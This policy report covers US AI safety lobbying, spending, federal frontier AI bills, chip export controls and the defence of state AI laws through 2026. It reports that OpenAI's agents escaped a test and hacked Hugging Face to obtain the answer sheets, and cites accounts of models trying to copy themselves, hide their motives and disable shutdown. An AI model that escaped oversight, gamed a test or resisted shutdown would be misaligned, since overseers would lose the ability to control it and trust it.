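Licensing was in trouble well before the center closed. By the spring of 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict rules for frontier AI, joined by Nvidia, several AI start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was much more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Meta had a particular reason to object, because a government license would have been hard to reconcile with releasing its models for others to use freely.

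Some important members had become less supportive of regulation by then. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, had been talking to IBM and its allies for months. He told Politico that licences for frontier AI were "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems, but he now wanted to know exactly what threat or harm a law would prevent. Senator Todd Young, one of Chuck Schumer's partners in the 2023 forums, thought people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned more about the models.

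Politico gave the campaign credit for this change, and the timing supports it. But Lieu's objection didn't depend on anything a lobbyist had told him. He wanted to hear about a specific danger, and briefings based on expert warnings didn't describe one. Advocates had a better answer after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

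### What each side spends

The companies have far more people in Washington than the safety groups do. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Most of them represented corporations. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

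Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their lobbying spending from a small base. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, while Anthropic nearly tripled its own, to $3.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that all three companies set spending records in the third quarter. Nvidia's spending has risen most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025. Meta still spends more than any of them. It reported nearly $6 million for the second quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, and $5.9 million for the third, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*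 (2026).

The table compares these sums with those of the safety groups. Each 2026 company figure is the total for two quarters, and the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are calculated from the growth that the Financial Times reported.

| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | At most $139,139, its total expenses | Cause IQ |
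| Center for AI Policy | December 2023 to June 2025 | About $0.5 million | Legis1 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | July to September 2024 | $230,000 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | All reports since April 2024 | $2.81 million | Legis1 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | April to June 2026 | Two reports of $110,000 each | Legis1 |
| Nvidia | 2024 | $640,000 | Infobae |
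| Anthropic | January to June 2025 | About $1.2 million | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | Just over $1.1 million | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | April to September 2026 | $4.1 million | Issue One, Infobae |
| Nvidia | April to September 2026 | $3.4 million | Issue One, Infobae |
| OpenAI | April to September 2026 | $2.7 million | Issue One, Infobae |
| Meta | April to September 2026 | $11.9 million | Issue One, Gold |

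ARI's total recorded spending is less than half of what Meta spends in one quarter. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, another safety group, complained in October 2026 that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. His complaint fits Meta better than Anthropic, whose lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But Anthropic also lobbies for its own commercial interests, so its spending can't simply be counted with the safety groups' spending.

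### What the filings miss

Companies report one total for all their lobbying, so the table overstates what Meta spends on AI. Meta's total also covers content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's two reports name no area of interest, so its money may have gone to AI policy or to another of the funder's causes.

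Organisations also count their lobbying spending in different ways. The form lets them use the definition of lobbying in the disclosure act or one from the tax code. Nvidia uses the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the disclosure act. Published totals can differ even for a single company. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Nvidia's total for 2025 as $4.9 million, but Infobae gives $6 million.

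A similar gap appears in the third quarter of 2026. The filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $5.8 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. That can't be the whole explanation, because each company's filed total already reflects the method it chose. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

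Lobbyists can describe their work in almost no detail. In 2024 ARI wrote that it had lobbied on "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", while Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names seven bills. Even a named bill doesn't show which side the lobbyist took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes, and a large sum doesn't prove that the lobbyist achieved anything.

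Much of the safety groups' work is missing from the registered lobbying totals because the disclosure act generally does not cover research, polling, public campaigns or unpaid volunteers. ControlAI's 195,000 constituent messages could matter more to a member than a paid lobbyist's visit, but they don't count as lobbying contacts. Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file under their own names rather than their members'. The filings are good evidence that the companies outspend the safety groups on professional lobbyists, but they don't show either side's total spending on influence.

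### Different arguments for Republicans and Democrats

In late 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI Action lobbied on several bills about advanced chips, one about children and chatbots, and another about AI's effect on jobs. That range would give a lobbyist something to discuss in almost any office.

With Republicans, advocates often begin with national security. Mark Beall, the former Defense Department official who dismissed the idea that effective altruists had duped Washington, leads lobbying for the AI Policy Network. He has discussed loss of control over AI on Fox News and before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Democrats can be receptive to this argument too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that, at a hearing of that committee, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was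 safe.

The China argument can also work against advocates who use it. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. An advocate who wins a member's vote for chip controls by stressing that race also gives the member a reason to oppose limits on American companies. The Center for AI Policy, whose licensing bill would have imposed such limits, published research on what it saw as the flaws in the race argument.

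Child safety avoids this problem and gives social conservatives a reason to act that doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter, which suggests how far such an alliance can extend. The letter also asked Congress to consider further protections for children who use chatbots, though it described them as an addition to its main demands.

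Democrats hear more about corporate power and jobs. The letter's complaint that AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" closely matches Senator Elizabeth Warren's view. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in December, she said his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). The themes are not strictly partisan, and one observer told Bloomberg Government that AI gave populists on the left and right a chance to come together.

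García Martínez advises against changing the message to suit the party. In Britain, she found that a politician's party was a weaker predictor of how a meeting would go than whether they had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology. She also warns that colleagues compare notes. An advocate can honestly discuss chips with one office and jobs with another, but it is riskier to tell one that AI safety will help America win the race and the other that the race must stop. Party probably matters more in Washington than in London, however, because Donald Trump and the Speaker have both spoken against restrictions.

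### Quiet persuasion or a public call for a halt?

Advocates disagree about how openly to talk about extinction and whether to demand that companies stop. Those who favour quiet work want to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, and rely on offices that trust them enough to accept changes to a bill. Those who go public believe politicians won't act on a danger until they know their colleagues and voters worry about it too.

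ControlAI's British campaign is the favourite evidence of advocates who prefer public campaigning. Staffers and MPs warned the group early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later did. García Martínez concludes that advocates should not water down a central message because a few insiders dislike it. The signatures show that the insiders were wrong about the word. They are weaker evidence of how Congress would vote, because the British statement asked for "binding regulation" in general terms and put no company out of business.

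In September 2026, dozens of lawmakers promoted proposals to regulate AI models after a public warning from Jacob Coxon, whose post about leaving Anthropic went viral, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI agency, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, who had accused donor-funded AI fellows of serving their funders, told a television audience, "This is scary stuff," and said he hoped to make progress on a bill that Klobuchar was preparing on catastrophic risks.

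Years of private briefings had produced nothing as visible as that week. But other events added to the effect of Coxon's post. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown lawmakers a real incident, and Amodei called for companies to slow down within days of the post. Earlier briefings may also have made some offices readier to respond. Lawmakers still proposed different responses. Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, while Klobuchar's bill would have developers work with government experts to test their models. Someone still had to write legislation that both parties could support, and the quieter groups have an advantage in doing that.

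The two methods can help or hinder each other. When some advocates demand a ban, a member of Congress may see a testing bill as a reasonable compromise. But the member may instead come to associate AI safety with shutting down an industry, and refuse even a testing requirement. Nobody has shown which reaction is more common.

Public campaigning grew in the last weeks of 2026. Irreplaceable, a new group, launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier AI developers, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress without a pause. She cited a more engaged public and the states that had begun passing their own AI laws.

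## What federal rules has the movement sought, and which did it get?

As of early December 2026, no federal law required a company to test a frontier AI model before releasing it. AI safety advocates had been asking Congress for such a law since 2023, but had obtained executive orders and agency programmes instead, which a president can create within months and a successor can cancel just as fast. The advocates had more success with limits on exports of advanced chips, which national security officials also wanted for other reasons.

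### Licences, reports and tests, 2023–2025

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman that May, published a short framework for an AI law. It proposed an independent body to license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The framework also called for export limits and a right to sue AI companies over harms.

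Licensing had support inside and outside the movement. Jeff Alstott of RAND had sent his own licensing plan to congressional staffers five months earlier, and Blumenthal's office had a fellow paid by Horizon. But Altman had also suggested licences at the May hearing, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated them at the time. The senators could have got the idea from any of these people. They never turned the whole framework into a bill, and the industry's 2024 campaign left licensing with few defenders in Congress.

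President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required less and took effect without a vote. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

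The order gave officials warning of upcoming releases but no power to stop them. It is the clearest case of a federal rule that the movement influenced, because RAND helped draft it. Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than 15 months old. Later bills reused its threshold.

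The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023, continued after the order ended. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and tested models with the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before release. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was a former OpenAI researcher with long-standing EA ties.

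In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. CAISI kept testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light regulation.

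CAISI is a partial and fragile success for the advocates. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls its funding precarious and puts its budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. No statute protects it, though members of both parties have introduced bills to give it a legal basis. One of those bills went into a large House draft in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

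Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy, instead of licences, for models above the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part but not to pass, so a company could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

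By then Hawley had a visible role on AI, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). AI companies were more reserved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that he had not endorsed the oversight bill before Congress that autumn. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not become law.

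### Controls on advanced chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. A government can count chips and block their export, which it can't do with an algorithm. National security officials see chip controls as a way to keep China behind in military AI. Safety advocates have another reason to support the controls, which is that a government that knows where the chips are can more easily enforce limits on how anyone uses them.

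In October 2022, the Commerce Department began restricting sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by selling slightly weaker versions, and a year later the department extended the rules to cover those. In his last days in office, Biden set limits for most of the world, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew that rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

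People funded by the movement worked on these controls, including RAND analysts and a Horizon fellow at the bureau that enforces them. The controls might have existed without their work. Rivalry with China was reason enough for both administrations, and officials with no interest in EA had wanted to restrict China's access to American technology for years.

Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. His administration agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which are more powerful than those it had previously been allowed to sell in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000,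 and the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

A ban on exports does little if buyers can smuggle the chips, so some advocates want the chips to report where they are. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a coded message to which only that chip can send the correct reply, then times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Several such computers in different places can narrow the area enough to show whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has campaigned for such checks. Bill Foster, one of the act's House sponsors, spoke at the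 Center for AI Policy's demonstration for congressional staff.

A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres without moving any hardware. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole.

Chip controls are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, because members of Congress treat it as essential and attach other measures to it. In the first attempt, the Senate added Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act to its defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, but the final version left out the provision giving American buyers priority. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the law did include provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. One told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including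 systems that might match human abilities in every area. Safety groups had lobbied on the annual defence bill for at least two years, but no public evidence links them to this provision.

Prospects for the next defence bill are better, mainly because of a scandal. In November 2026 Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang told Congress that he had known of neither the suspicions about her nor any diversion of chips. Members of both parties are now trying to add parts of four chip bills to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Lau and colleagues:

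- The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.
- The Chip Security Act covers location checks.
- The MATCH Act deals with the equipment used to make chips.
- The BLADE Act is a more recent Senate proposal.

Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have both said they support adding chip restrictions. Amodei has asked Congress to pass the first three bills on the list, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Advocates and researchers had prepared the case for location checks well before the scandal, so lawmakers had a proposal ready when they wanted one. But if lawmakers vote for the restrictions, they will do so more out of anger at Nvidia and suspicion of China than out of fear of losing control of AI.

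### The frontier AI bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act on 4 December. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The article appeared in Transformer, whose publisher has received money from Open Philanthropy, and it ranks the bills by how strongly they would restrain developers. A reader who fears overregulation could accept its description of the bills and reverse the ranking. The AI Kill Switch Act, an earlier and narrower bill, also belongs in the comparison.

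Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June. A safety group had complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

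The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and have an outside auditor check each year that it has done so.
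- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the department, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control.

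The bill's weakest point as a safety measure is its standard for acceptable precautions. Under the official text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard sets no upper limit on that risk, so a very useful model could pass while still being quite dangerous. The verifiers would also propose their own tests, subject to the department's approval. Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

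The coverage rule also has a gap, because the regulator may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could change the law to cover them.

A stronger emergency power would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on new findings. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

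Trahan revised the bill in November. Her new version would preserve stronger state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to it.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917)** on the same day as FRONTIER. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency.

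Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The revenue test would leave out a system that a developer has built but not yet sold, although a dangerous model could cause harm before then.

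A company could also formally meet the requirement with a switch that fails to stop the system it was meant for. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the means of shutting them down.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Maloy backed it because companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

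Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

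It is also the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, and to keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. Amodei asked for something similar on 30 November, when he urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their frontier models to train successors, to allow time for safety testing. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limits on growth in capabilities would need an agreed way of measuring them, which CAISI would have to find with its small budget.

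Timing is a further problem. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** in the same week as the SAFE AI Act draft. In September he had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill goes further by requiring a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which revives an idea from 2023. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law.

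| Bill | Who is covered | What testing or precaution | Does release need approval? | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned $500 million the year before | A working means of shutdown; incident reports | No | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest companies | No | Commerce can suspend a model for 45 or 90 days at a time |
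| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models and their developers | Government evaluators test before internal or outside use | No licence, but models must meet federal standards and Commerce can block release | Commerce can order a halt |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models and their developers | Private verifiers | Yes | Government can block dangerous models |

There is real disagreement over whether the testers should be private or governmental. Private verifiers can hire specialists quickly and pay them well, but the companies they judge would also be their customers. FRONTIER tries to limit this conflict of interest with licensing rules and yearly reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* supports independent checks but acknowledges that the private market for them does not exist yet. Government evaluators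 would not depend on company fees, but CAISI would need money for many more staff to place evaluators in every leading laboratory.

In a letter of 16 September, safety groups asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to do more. As introduced, FRONTIER included only the audits. The SAFE AI Act would set binding standards and let states go further, with government evaluators doing the outside checking. Congress moved towards the advocates during the autumn, but so did public opinion, and the overlap between the bills and the letter is not evidence that the letter caused it.

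Anthropic asked for less than the safety groups, at least in private. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release even harder to stop. Many AI safety advocates also criticised it. Six weeks later Amodei published an essay calling for auditors with employee-like access and speed limits on self-improvement. The company may have changed its mind or may have wanted different things from a bill and an essay, but either way its lobbying doesn't represent the movement's.

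Two other proposals lie at opposite ends of the debate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently, which is what ControlAI and PauseAI ask for. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, has been working with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on a compromise. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described it as a long way from a deal.

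### What the Hugging Face breach changed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. Semafor reported that the models were trying to get the test's answer sheets. Two days later, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER.

The breach can't have shaped much of either text. FRONTIER came from the June draft, and the printed bill carries a drafting stamp from the morning of 22 July. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach, as Broadband Breakfast points out. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, while the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Anyone writing a bill in response to the breach would hardly have included those exclusions. FRONTIER fits the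 breach better because it would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

The breach did give members a reason for the bills that they could explain to voters. In 2024, Lieu had wanted to know exactly what harm an AI law would prevent, and now he could point to one. The press tied his bill closely to the incident, as in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

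The disclosure did not make Congress vote any faster that summer. More than six weeks later, on 4 September, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that lawmakers were busy with other matters and the Senate was away until the 14th. The House was about to leave until after the midterms. In July, the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills drawn from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. FRONTIER had not yet had a hearing. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said.

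New proposals came faster after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and issued his public warning. Gold reported that the warning had gotten some lawmakers' attention, but the members who responded kept citing the breach. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents and identifying who built them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the committee responsible for FRONTIER, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". When Jacobs released the SAFE AI Act outline in November, she complained that companies were still writing their own rules while their models broke out of tests and hacked other firms.

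The breach thus changed what members were willing to propose more than how quickly Congress acted. In 2024 they had asked whether loss of control was a real danger, and by late 2026 they were arguing about who should be able to switch a model off. The breach's effect is hard to separate from that of voters, who had also become more worried about AI and gave Democrats control of both chambers in November.

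Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, still hopes to pass his bill in the remaining weeks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier AI rules but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas could be included in a final law.

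### What advocates asked for and what they got

In the last column of the table, advocates get credit only where there is evidence that they, or people they funded, worked on a measure or its main idea. Supporting a bill is not enough.

| Ask | Measure | Outcome by early December 2026 | Credit to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Dead, though the MONITOR Act revives the idea | Some: RAND's Alstott circulated a plan, but OpenAI also backed licences |
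| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Biden's order, 2023 | Executive action, revoked January 2025 | Strong: RAND helped to draft the order |
| A federal body to test frontier models | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Executive action, still in force under a new name | Some: people with EA ties helped to run it |
| Compulsory federal evaluation | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Pending | Unclear |
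| Limits on chip exports to China | Commerce Department rules since 2022 | Executive action, loosened in 2025 and partly tightened in November 2026 | Some: funded experts contributed, but rivalry with China was the main cause |
| Priority for American chip buyers | GAIN AI Act | Dropped from the 2026 defence law | Unclear: Banks hosted a Horizon fellow |
| Planning for advanced AI in the military | 2026 defence law | Law | Unclear: safety groups lobbied on defence bills |
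| Location checks on chips | Chip Security Act | Pending, possibly in the 2027 defence bill | Some: safety groups promoted the idea |
| A permanent ban on selling China the best chips | AI OVERWATCH Act | Pending, possibly in the 2027 defence bill | Little: the Nvidia scandal drives it |
| Power to shut down dangerous systems | AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | Unclear |
| Independent audits and emergency orders | FRONTIER Act | Pending; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte | Unclear: safety groups wanted audits, and the breach helped |
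| Federal safety standards or approval before release | SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | SAFE in draft, MONITOR pending | Unclear: both resemble older proposals from advocates |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders–Casar proposal | Proposed, with little sign of a majority | Unclear: ControlAI and PauseAI sought the same ban |

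## Why has it defended state AI laws against Congress and the White House?

California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025 while Congress was still debating its own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by state legislator Alex Bores, imposes similar duties.

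AI safety advocates had good reasons to prefer national rules. A dangerous model can do harm in every state at once, and only the federal government can restrict chip exports or test a model against classified knowledge of weapons. But Congress can also preempt, or override, state laws without replacing them. Because there was no federal law on frontier AI, preemption would have freed developers from nearly every binding duty that legislators had written with catastrophic risks in mind. Advocates who wanted federal rules therefore defended state laws in California and New York.

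### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Donald Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, estimates that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money. A state that enforced AI rules would have risked losing funds for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

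Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)). It would have left general laws, such as those against fraud, in force. The legal research institute LawAI said it offered "essentially nothing" to replace laws specific to AI.

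Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the clause would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, objected that the compromise would give technology companies new protection against lawsuits and state rules. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

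The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Only one senator voted to keep it, so nearly all of its supporters, who had struggled to find enough votes, must have voted to remove it in the end. Some of the 99 still favoured preemption on other terms, including Blackburn, who proposed a bill the following year that would override state AI laws.

### The coalition behind the vote

The contest was over a few Republican senators. Their party held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, four Republican votes would make a majority.

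State officials were best placed to reach Republican senators, who find it harder to ignore a governor of their own party than a consumer group. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants.

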